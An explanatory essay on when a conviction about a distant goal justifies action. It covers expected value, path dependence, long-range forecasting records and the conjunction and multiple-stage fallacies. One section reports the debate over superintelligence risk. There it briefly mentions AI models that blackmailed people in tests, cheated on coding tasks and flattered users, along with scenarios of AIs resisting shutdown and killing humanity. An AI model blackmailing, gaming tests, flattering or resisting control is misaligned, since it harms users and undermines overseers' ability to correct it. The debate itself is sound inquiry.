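# Acting on a Distant Goal When the Path Is Unknown

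## What does it mean to act on a distant goal without knowing the path?

People and governments sometimes work towards an outcome decades away without being able to describe the steps that would get them there. An *end state* is a distant outcome that a person predicts, wants or aims at. The *path* is the sequence of steps between the present and that end state, and a *conviction* is a firmly held belief about an end state. Philosophers, decision theorists and policy analysts have argued, mostly in separate literatures, over when a conviction justifies action while the path remains unclear.

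The record of such action is mixed. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND, name the West's Cold War strategy of containment and the promotion of the first transcontinental railroads in the United States as impressive long-range successes. They credit experience, rules of thumb and perhaps some luck. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2019), in *Compass Points*, describes a failure. Socialists expected a central plan to improve people's lives by replacing the anarchy of the market, but the unintended consequences of planning defeated that aim. People believed firmly in the goal in all three cases, so the firmness of a belief cannot justify acting on it.

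### Three convictions

"We know where this is going" can express at least three different beliefs: that an outcome would be very good or very bad, that it will happen, or that people can bring it about. Each can be true while the others are false. An eclipse will happen, but nobody can cause or prevent it. Two governments may be able to reach a treaty and still never do so because neither will try.

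Wright sorts proposals for a different society by similar tests. An alternative is desirable if it would be good as described, viable if it would keep producing the hoped-for results once in place, and achievable if people could get there from here. He nests the tests, so only some desirable alternatives are viable, and only some viable ones are achievable. Viability belongs with the conviction about value, but people easily skip it. The communist formula that each gives according to ability and receives according to need describes an attractive condition but almost no institutions. Central planning had institutions but was not viable. Viability can also depend on a society's culture. Wright suggests that a generous basic income might work in a country with a strong work ethic and sense of collective obligation but fail in a highly atomistic, consumerist one.

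People often mistake the conviction that something *will* happen for a reason to act. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) contrasts a player who predicts a loss, on evidence that the opponent is better, with a player who decides to lose, on considerations that count in favour of losing. Evidence that the opponent is better gives the player a reason to expect a loss, but no reason to throw the game. Similarly, evidence that a new social order is coming is no reason to help it along, unless the order would be good and the help would make a difference.

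Marx's theory, as Wright reads it, combines these convictions. Marx predicted that capitalism must destroy itself. He also held that workers, organising as the crisis deepened, would build socialism by experiment, which is a belief about what people can reach. Wright rejects the prediction because he thinks the grounds for claiming that capitalism's crises must worsen over time are questionable. Even if the prediction were correct, it would follow only that something must replace capitalism, not that the replacement would be the one the workers wanted.

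### Three kinds of ignorance

Not knowing the path can mean several things. Suppose a government wants to rid its territory of a disease. It may not know *which steps* to take, because there is no vaccine and researchers disagree about whether to look for one or to attack the insect that carries the infection. It may know the steps but not *how likely each one is* to succeed, because nobody has run a vaccination campaign in that terrain. Or it may not know *whether any path exists*, because the infection may survive in wild animals whatever people do.

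These gaps affect different parts of a decision. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, explains that standard decision theory starts from a table. The rows list the available acts, the columns list the possible states of the world, and each cell gives the consequence of one act in one state. The table is easy to draw up for roulette, where the rows are the bets and the columns are the slots. A government that does not know the odds has the table but no probabilities for its columns. If it does not know the steps, some rows are missing. If it does not know whether a path exists, it cannot tell whether any cell contains the goal. Helgeson points out that decision theorists have done a good deal to help people who lack exact probabilities, but much less to help those who have not yet drawn the table.

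When the goal is social, Wright argues, what people can achieve depends partly on what they think would work, whereas a physical limit, such as the maximum speed of travel, holds whatever anyone believes. A group that comes to believe in an alternative may therefore open a path that was closed before. This gives some support to people who act early on a conviction, but not much, since Wright also warns that judgments of what is achievable are vulnerable to wishful thinking.

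### Credence, expected value and the difference made

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Briggs, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, illustrates this with a walker who puts the chance of rain at 60 percent. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 units, rain or shine. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the values were instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it, the order of preference would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected value, at 4.4 against 4. So a decision requires some idea of how much better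 an end state would be than the alternatives, not just the conviction that it would be better.

The probability used in the sum is the probability of the outcome if one does the act. Subtracting the probability of the same outcome if one does not act gives the *difference made*, which is the change in the outcome's probability due to one's own action. By the basic test, one should act if the difference made, multiplied by the value at stake, exceeds the value of what one gives up by acting.

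Suppose a project would be worth 1,000 units if it succeeded, and contributing to it means giving up 10 units. Since 10 is 1 percent of 1,000, the contribution is worth making only if it raises the chance of success by more than 1 percentage point.

| Chance without the contribution | Chance with it | Difference made | Expected gain | Gain after the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0 points | 0 | −10 |
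| 5% | 8% | 3 points | 30 | +20 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 0.5 points | 5 | −5 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 points | 20 | +10 |

Someone who is 95 percent sure of success whatever anyone does has no reason to pay. Someone who expects the project to fail, but whose contribution raises its chance of success from 5 to 8 percent, gains an expected 30 units by paying 10. Confidence that the goal will be reached is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for acting. The bottom row shows that a confident person may also have good reason to pay, if the payment still raises the chance of success.

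An ancient dispute shows why the words "whatever anyone does" matter here. The Stoics, a Greek school of philosophy, held that a chain of causes fixes everything that happens. Their critics replied with the "lazy argument", which *The Stoics on Fate and Freedom* (O'Keefe, 2016) illustrates with a snakebite. Fate has settled whether the victim will recover or die, the argument goes, so there is no point in going to the hospital. Chrysippus, the third head of the school, answered that some events are "co-fated". If fate has settled that the victim will recover, it has also settled the trip to the hospital that causes the recovery, and it can still be true that the victim would die without the trip.

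Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victim is 95 percent sure of going to the hospital and has a 99 percent chance of recovery there and a 19 percent chance at home. The overall credence in recovery is then 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.19, or 95 percent, as in the top row of the table. Yet going to the hospital raises the chance of recovery by 80 percentage points. (Some decision theorists, including Spohn and Levi, object to assigning probabilities to an act one is still deliberating about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, the 95 percent credence in going should not enter into the decision, which should depend only on the 99 and the 19.) The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended Marxism along the same lines. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) quotes his remark that if a socialist revolution is inevitable, it is inevitable because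 of what rational people are going to do. Such a prediction still depends on what people do together, though any one person may have little effect.

### Why the path matters to the test

The path isn't part of the test, but it matters because people usually need to know something about it to estimate how much difference an action makes, and small errors in that estimate can outweigh everything else.

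Even when the path to a goal is short and familiar, as in voting, the goal's importance does not by itself make it rational to act. In *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016), Jason Brennan imagines Sally, who correctly believes that one candidate would do a trillion dollars more good than the other. That alone does not make it rational for her to vote, just as a large jackpot does not make it rational to buy a lottery ticket. The expected value of her vote is the difference in value between the candidates times the chance that her vote is decisive, minus what she gives up to vote, including whatever else she could have done with the time.

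Estimates of the chance that one vote breaks a tie differ enormously. One model treats each voter as a weighted coin. If 122 million voters are each 50.5 percent likely to support a candidate whose victory is worth $33 billion, the expected value of a vote in this model is $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰, because the favourite leads by more than a million votes on average and a tie practically never happens. Estimates from past American elections give a voter in a very close state about a 1 in 10 million chance of breaking a tie, which would make a vote for the same candidate worth about $3,300.

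Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, defends the optimists. On two weak modelling assumptions, if each candidate has at least a 10 percent chance of winning, a voter in a country of a million citizens has a one in a million or better chance of deciding the result, and the same pattern holds for countries of any size. In a larger country the chance may be smaller, but proportionally more people stand to benefit. A public-spirited voter therefore has reason to vote if the average benefit per citizen is more than twice the cost of voting. The benefit must be more than twice the cost because, without the tie-breaking vote, something like a coin toss would have decided the election, so the vote only raises the candidate's chance of winning from about half to certainty. Critics have questioned how realistic the model is. Brennan adds that if single votes can do this much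 expected good, they can do as much expected harm when the voter has misjudged the candidates.

For a distant goal, each kind of ignorance affects a different part of the calculation. Suppose a contribution to the project worth 1,000 units would raise its chance of success by 4 points if any path exists. If the contributor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that one does, the expected increase is 0.8 points and the contribution fails the test. At 30 percent, the expected increase is 1.2 points and the contribution passes. If the contributor knows the steps but can only estimate the increase as between half a point and 4 points, the expected gain is between 5 and 40 units, and the test is inconclusive until the contributor narrows the range. If the steps are unknown, the cost is uncertain too, because the 10 units may be only the first of many payments.

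Other people will have to take some of the later steps towards a distant goal. Lempert and colleagues treat it as a defining feature of the long term that the people living in that future will unavoidably shape it through their decisions. A first step towards a goal eighty years away makes a difference only through what later generations choose to do with it.

### Deep uncertainty

These estimates break down under what Lempert and colleagues call *deep uncertainty*, in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the right model of how the main forces relate to one another, the probabilities to assign to the key variables in that model, and how to value the possible outcomes.

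The words "cannot agree" make the definition broader than it may look. A parliament split between two parties, each sure of its own forecast, is in deep uncertainty even though none of its members feels uncertain. Conviction can therefore be a cause of deep uncertainty as well as a response to it. The definition also overlaps only partly with ignorance of the path. Without a model the steps are unclear, and without probabilities the odds are unclear, but a dispute about values concerns the end state and could persist between people who knew the whole path. Helgeson describes deep uncertainty more loosely and includes doubt about which actions are or will be available, which is closer to the case where nobody knows whether a path exists.

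Expected value has some difficulty here because the standard theory requires a single probability for every event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a survey of the theory's rivals, lists imprecise probabilities as one of four main challenges to the theory, along with infinite value, goods that resist comparison, and aversion to risk.

Writers on distant goals disagree about how much of the basic test to keep. Longtermists keep the test and apply it to the very distant future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. They measure benefits against a status quo, so a very small difference can pass the test if enough future lives depend on it. Advocates of piecemeal reform put little trust in estimates of a distant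 end state, and prefer to correct present evils one at a time and check the results. Lempert and colleagues, who study decisions under deep uncertainty, ask which actions today would be consistent with people's long-term interests across a great many plausible futures, rather than what the long-term future will bring. One of their objections to forecasting first and acting afterwards, made in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, is that such "predict-then-act" methods make experts overconfident and exclude other people from the conversation.

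## Can an outcome be foreseen when the steps to it cannot?

To apply the basic test, a person has to estimate how likely an end state is with and without some action. They can sometimes do this without forecasting the path, because the results of some processes are far more predictable than the steps. In other processes, early accidents determine the result, and nobody can foresee it even if they understand the rules perfectly.

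### Why an end can be easier to predict than its path

If a coin lands heads 55 percent of the time, someone who calls heads on every flip will be wrong 45 times in 100, and studying the coin cannot improve on that. The chance that heads win a clear majority is about 50 percent in ten flips, 82 percent in 100 flips and 99.9 percent in 1,000 flips. In 1,000 flips, the expected number of heads is 550, with a typical deviation of √(1,000 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 16. Heads lose their majority only if the count falls at least 50 below expectation, which is more than three times that deviation. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of flips, but chance variation grows only with the square root of that number, so a longer path makes the outcome easier to predict.

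Population forecasts work similarly. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review of old forecasts, includes one from 1980 that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. This was close to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion, although nobody could have foreseen the individual births and deaths that produced it.

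This kind of confidence depends on the errors being independent, because an error that affects every step in the same direction does not cancel out. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that somebody has swapped the coin for one that lands heads only 45 percent of the time. The chance of a heads majority in 1,000 flips then drops to about 90 percent, and a million more flips would not raise it.

Physical equilibrium also makes outcomes predictable. If someone drops 20 grams of ice at 0 °C into 200 grams of water at 80 °C, in a cup that loses no heat, the ice will melt and the water will settle at about 65 °C. This is predictable even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will go, because the total energy stays constant and the arrangements of molecules that spread the heat evenly vastly outnumber those that leave the ice intact. Stirring changes how long the melting takes but hardly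 affects the final temperature. Some physical systems have more than one possible resting place, though. A ball on a ridge between two valleys will end up at the bottom of one of them, and a gust of wind may determine which.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, describes a third source of foresight in the essay *Belief in Intelligence*. A weak chess player cannot tell which move Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, will make next, or which move an ordinary grandmaster would make. In both cases the weak player's best guess is the move that he or she thinks is strongest. Yet the weak player expects Kasparov to beat the grandmaster. The forecast of the coin total came from adding up what the forecaster knew about each flip. Here the guesses about moves are the same for both players, so the expectation that Kasparov will win must come from knowledge of something other than the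 individual moves.

An observer can expect Kasparov to win a chess game without foreseeing his moves, by knowing what he wants and how good he is at getting it. Yudkowsky's other example is a visitor whose friend drives to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but can predict the arrival, and would be just as confident if the drive began in another part of town. The visitor must believe that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans well enough, and knows the city. The prediction does not depend on particular streets, because the friend will take another road if one is closed.

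Such a forecast depends on being right about the agent's goal. If the friend secretly meant to drive somewhere else, the prediction would be wrong, even though the first dozen turns might look normal. The agent must also be stronger than whatever stands in the way. When two champions of equal strength play, knowing that both want to win doesn't help predict the winner. Many distant public goals are more like that game than the drive, because several capable parties want different outcomes.

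### When early accidents decide the end

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the particular steps it happened to take. The standard example is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour.

If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the chance of drawing red again rises to 2/3. Two draws therefore produce two reds with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By the same reasoning, they produce two blues with probability 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After any number of draws *n*, every possible count of reds from 0 to *n* has the same probability, 1/(*n* + 1). In the long run the share of red balls settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 1.

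The forecast improves with the early draws. Before the first draw, the probability that red will have the long-run majority is 50 percent. If nine of the first ten balls are red, the urn holds ten red and two blue, and the probability rises to 99.4 percent.

The urn's long-run share of red is hard to forecast at the start but easy to influence. Adding one red ball before the first draw raises the expected share from 50 to about 67 percent. Adding it after 1,000 draws, when the urn holds 501 balls of each colour, raises the expected share from 50 to about 50.05 percent. With the biased coin, a majority of heads is already 99.9 percent certain, so turning one tail into a head barely changes its probability. A single vote likewise matters most in an election that nobody can predict. People often cannot both be sure of an outcome and make a large difference to it.

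Past data may not show which sort of process is at work. Draws from Pólya's urn have exactly the same statistical pattern as flips of a coin whose bias somebody picked at random between 0 and 1 before the first flip. If 70 percent of 10,000 draws are red, an observer can forecast the next 10,000 quite well, but cannot tell from the record whether the 70 percent was fixed from the beginning or grew out of a few early accidents. To find out, the observer must either know whether the rule lets one draw change the odds of later ones, or watch several urns that start from the same position. Social forecasters can rarely do either, and their nearest substitute is to compare countries or markets that started out alike.

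Before trusting a forecast of a distant outcome, one needs to know whether the process corrects deviations, as the driver does after a road closure, or amplifies them, as the urn does. One also needs reason to think that whatever drives the process, whether a bias, a physical law or somebody's goal, will last until the outcome is reached. A forecast is also safer when it describes the outcome broadly. For example, one can safely predict that the ball will come to rest in a valley while only guessing which one.

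### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against theories that claim to find laws of historical development, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the future course of history cannot be predicted by any rational or scientific method. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that no such method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He defended the second premise on logical grounds. Anyone who could state today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already possess the discovery, so it would be today's knowledge. Faster calculation does not help, because a machine cannot predict its own future results either.

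The best reply accepts that the content of a discovery cannbe predicted, but holds that its existence and effects can be. Someone can predict that a disease will have a vaccine within thirty years without knowing how to make the vaccine. Birds showed that heavy bodies could fly long before any engineer knew what a working aircraft would look like, so a forecaster could have expected human flight while being wrong about every detail of the design. In such cases the unpredictable knowledge concerns the path, and the outcome does not depend on which discovery comes first. Popper's own conclusion was also limited. His argument rules out predictions of history only to the extent that growing knowledge influences it, and it leaves room for predictions of what will happen under stated conditions.

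Popper's argument still counts against many confident forecasts. A careful planner in 1880 could have projected fifty years of growth in a city's horse traffic and missed the car. To be sure of an outcome, a forecaster has to believe that no discovery will prevent it, and by Popper's reasoning nobody can list the discoveries to check. So the reply works for forecasts of outcomes that almost any discovery would bring closer, but not for forecasts that a single invention could overturn.

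### How well long-range forecasts have done

Few studies have measured the accuracy of long-range forecasts, partly because old forecasts were often too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy found. In the longest careful test, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored probabilities that forecasters had given in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years ahead.

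Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether secession, force or negotiation would change particular borders. The researchers counted people who had worked or published on a topic as specialists. There were four nuclear specialists in 1988, and eleven nuclear specialists and nine border specialists in 1997. The rest were well-educated generalists. Most people finished the nuclear questions in about an hour.

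Tetlock and colleagues graded the answers mainly with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers compared people with two simple rules. One predicted no change anywhere, and the other used the actual frequency of such events as the forecast for every country, which nobody could have known in advance.

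| Topic | Years ahead | Predict no change | Use true frequency | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

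On questions about nuclear weapons, specialists' forecasts had half the error of the true-frequency rule, even 25 years ahead. Specialists gave an average probability of 72 percent to proliferation that happened within that time and 9 percent to proliferation that did not, while generalists gave 52 and 13 percent. On questions about borders, specialists did no better than generalists, and by 25 years forecasters barely beat the rule. Error also grew with time about two and a half times as fast on the border questions as on the nuclear ones.

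Accuracy fell with distance on both topics, which gives little support to the idea that ends are easier to predict than intermediate points. But the nuclear forecasts resemble Yudkowsky's airport drive in one respect. One forecaster in 1997 reasoned from what particular governments wanted and who could stop them, explaining that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, and that sanctions would not outweigh nationalist passions in South Asia and North Korea. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and a 25-year forecast did not have to name the dates. This kind of reasoning helps less with borders, which depend on the clash of many parties with opposed aims. The researchers did not test this explanation of the difference between the topics. They suggest instead that the engineering principles behind a bomb are better defined than the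 political causes of border changes.

The evidence is thin. All the successes on nuclear weapons concern three countries, and 65 percent of all the judgments were zero because the answer scale moved in steps of 10 points. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they concede that a sceptic can attribute the results to easy questions in a calm period. They also show how one event could reverse the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent on average, and the generalists at 13 percent. The specialists scored better because no war came, but a war in that decade would have given them the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better).

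### The dispute over superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make a much bolder claim to foresee an outcome without knowing the steps to it. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in mental ability. It opens with a distinction between hard calls and easy calls, as does their online *Resources for Introduction*. In a passage that *Book Review* reproduces, they admit that they do not know when the world will end or what the headlines about AI will be in two or ten years. But they think it is an easy call that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence soon.

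Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains a story about how an AI might wipe out humanity. In *Resources for Part II*, they explain that the story is not a prediction, because each turn may be plausible but a particular sequence of turns quickly becomes very unlikely. They hold that the outcome is more predictable because many paths lead to it, and they gave the story several alternative branches to illustrate this. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk praises the comparisons that introduce the idea. A person who buys one lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers will win, and an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can track its molecules.

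These comparisons do not settle whether the superintelligence forecast is right, because it depends on different premises. In Yudkowsky's chess example, the weak player knows what Kasparov wants, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a mature AI's preferences would be practically impossible to predict. Their forecast therefore depends on the claims that almost any preferences the AI might have would lead it to kill people as a side effect, and that it would be able to do so. The lottery comparison supports the first claim only if training picks an AI's goals somewhat as a lottery picks numbers, without strongly favouring the few that would be safe.

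Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, dispute this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who defended voting.) They argue that training shapes an AI's motives closely. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people tastes that nobody could have foreseen from the pressure to reproduce. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution acts only on genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly, more like learning in a brain. For example, a person who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. A reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that training changes those connections only through a simple scoring rule and a simple updating procedure, so developers control much less than the comparison with a brain implies.

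The charge in the essay's title is about testability. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory supported by evidence, though they don't require proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. They call a theory functionally unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. Yudkowsky and Soares offer present-day evidence, including AI models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users to excess. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices and so count against the idea of alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares consider chatbots that seem friendly to be weak evidence, since companies trained them repeatedly until they talked that way. Barnett and colleagues respond that the same reasoning could explain away anyone's kindness, including a coworker's gift of homemade cookies.

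The critics also write that the theory most naturally predicts AIs that plot to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch AIs doing this. If the theory does predict this, it is testable, but friendly-seeming AIs may be only weak evidence against it. Suppose early AIs have an 80 percent chance of seeming friendly under the pessimists' theory, because training would make them seem so whatever their goals, and a 99 percent chance under the optimists' theory. Someone who began with equal credence in the two theories, and then found that early AIs seemed friendly, should lower their credence in the pessimists' theory from 50 to about 45 percent. When two theories predict nearly the same things about the present, present observations can't refute one or establish the other, so near certainty in the pessimists' theory must rest on its premises alone.

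Another forum reader defended relying on premises. If dangerous behaviour would appear only in very capable systems, the reader argued, its absence today does not refute the argument that it will appear later. This is sound, but familiar predictions also rest on experience. People can be nearly certain that an ice cube will melt because they have seen many melt, and they expect Kasparov to win because of his record. There is no such record for superintelligences. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the Mechanize essay, takes a middle position. It accepts the complaint about testing, and treats disagreement among the pessimists as a reason to be wary of high probabilities of doom, but not as a strong reason to dismiss the risk.

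Writers also disagree about whether the outcome depends on the path at all. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that safety methods tested on AIs too weak to kill everyone must work on the first try once an AI is strong enough to do so. If so, earlier corrections may do little to change the outcome. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs can resist control in some situations but not in others. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which cannot conquer the world. They expect developers to find and fix problems during that period, as they did between the early language models and GPT-5. A review in Lawfare says Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves three questions open: what happens before the first superhuman AI, how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, and whether a hostile one would win. Developers can gather evidence on part of this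 without building a superintelligence, by checking whether corrections that work on one generation of AI still work on the next, more capable one.

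## How likely is success when many steps must go right?

A government that wants to rid its territory of a disease must persuade parliament to pay, develop a vaccine, test it, make enough of it, deliver it to remote villages and convince people there to take it. Forecasters usually estimate the chance that such a plan succeeds by estimating the chance of each step and multiplying. Their estimate can be too high, because a detailed plan tends to sound likelier than it is, or too low, because a long enough list of steps can make almost anything sound impossible.

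### The chain rule

The chain rule of probability gives the chance that steps A, B and C all succeed:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps have succeeded. If each of the government's six steps has an 80 percent chance in this sense, the plan works with probability 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. A plan can therefore be likely to fail even if each step is likely to succeed once the earlier ones have. At 95 percent per step, the plan's chance is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74.

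The rule works even when the steps depend on one another. Planners go wrong when they use each step's chance as it looks today, before anything has succeeded. Suppose the health service now has a 50 percent chance of training enough nurses and a 50 percent chance of keeping the vaccine cold on the road. Multiplying gives 25 percent. But both steps depend on how well the service is run. If a service that managed the training would have a 90 percent chance of keeping the vaccine cold, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent.

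A planner who knows the chance of success each step has today, but not how the steps depend on one another, can still set limits on the chance that all of them succeed. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on solving hard problems in stages, proves that this chance is at most that of the least likely step and at least 1 minus the sum of the steps' chances of failure. For six steps at 95 percent each, it is between 70 and 95 percent. For six steps at 80 percent each, it could be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent.

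### Many paths to one end

Suppose the government has three ways to get rid of the disease. It could vaccinate people, attack the insect that carries the infection, or find a drug that clears it from the blood. Each path has six steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, so each path has about a 26 percent chance of working and a 74 percent chance of failing. If the paths succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.74³, or about 40 percent, which leaves about a 60 percent chance that at least one works. Someone can therefore predict that the government will probably succeed without knowing which path will work.

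The 60 percent chance holds only if somebody tries all three paths, or can move on to the next when one fails. A government that can afford only one programme, and must choose it without knowing which path will work, has a 26 percent chance.

The paths must also be able to fail separately. If all three begin with the same vote in parliament, the chance that at least one works is 0.8 × (1 − 0.67³), or about 56 percent, where 0.67 is the chance that a path fails in its other five steps. Ten such paths would raise the chance to 78 percent, and no number of paths could raise it above 80 percent, the chance that the vote passes. If the three paths shared their first five steps and differed only in the last, the chance would be 33 percent, little better than with one path.

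Each path also adds less to the chance of success when there are others. With independent paths, the first adds 26 percentage points, the second 19 and the third 14. Someone who funds the third programme therefore adds about half as much for the same money as someone who funds the first, although the programmes are equally good.

### Why detail makes a story more believable

A detailed story can't be more probable than a less detailed version of the same story, but people often judge that it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 undergraduates about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and, as a student, had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, 85 percent chose the feminist bank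 teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the *conjunction fallacy*. It is an error because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Even when the researchers asked people which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 percent made the mistake. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated both statements on a scale, 36 percent still did. The personality sketch caused the mistake. When the researchers left it out and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly.

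Some of the students might have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", but a misreading of that kind cannot explain what Tversky and Kahneman found at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. They questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. As Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, the first group never saw the longer statement, so they had no reason to read theirs as "suspension without an invasion".

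Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of the chance that both will happen. An invasion of Poland would have made a diplomatic break quite likely, but the invasion itself was improbable. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios tend to overrate success, because success usually comes through a sequence of likely steps, while a careful plan can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. A minister who reviews the vaccination plan one step at a time, for example, will approve every step, but the plan will still fail 74 percent of the time.

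### The multiple-stage fallacy

The opposite error, which Yudkowsky named the *multiple-stage fallacy*, is to make an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying probabilities that are too low. His example is a forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver, who ran the website FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6 percent.

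By early 2016, when Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put the nomination at 74 percent. Yudkowsky concedes that a low estimate in August 2015 might not have been crazy, and the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* puts the point when people could recognise Trump as a serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016. One event cannot refute a 2 percent forecast. The gap between 25 and 74 percent is better evidence against Silver's method, although traders had also seen how convincingly Trump was winning, which a list of stages does not record.

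One of the three mechanisms Yudkowsky identifies is poor conditioning. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 thought there was a 10 percent chance that Trump was far stronger than he looked, with a 95 percent chance of passing each stage, and a 90 percent chance that he was weak, with a 45 percent chance of passing each stage. His chance at the first stage is then 50 percent, as on Silver's list. But each success is evidence that he is strong, so his chances at the later stages, given the earlier successes, rise to 55, 62, 71, 79 and 86 percent. The product is 8 percent, five times Silver's figure. After four successes, the forecaster would give him a 68 percent chance of passing both remaining stages, close to the markets' estimate. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should condition on earlier successes tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds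 less than seeing one.

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016) show in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* that ignoring such dependence leads to a contradiction. Every other candidate also had to get attention, survive scrutiny, win early states and collect delegates, so by Silver's reasoning each of the 17 candidates would have had about a 2 percent chance. Those chances add up to roughly a third, but one of the candidates had to win. Equal chances would have been about 6 percent each, and Trump was leading in the polls.

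Forecasters also overlook alternatives. If a goal can be reached without one of the listed stages, that stage's probability should not be in the product. Yudkowsky does not think this mattered much in Silver's case, though Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam question whether losing a single stage would have ended a campaign.

The last reason these estimates come out too low is that people are reluctant to give high probabilities. If an event requires twenty stages and each has a true chance of 99 percent, the event happens 82 percent of the time. A forecaster who won't go above 90 percent for any stage will estimate 12 percent. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this. In early 2016 the markets gave Trump a 74 percent chance of the nomination, which implied something like a 90 percent chance that he would collect enough delegates and an 80 percent chance that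 he would then win the convention. Those numbers would have sounded reckless without the markets. Yudkowsky also says that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages, which lowers the estimate further.

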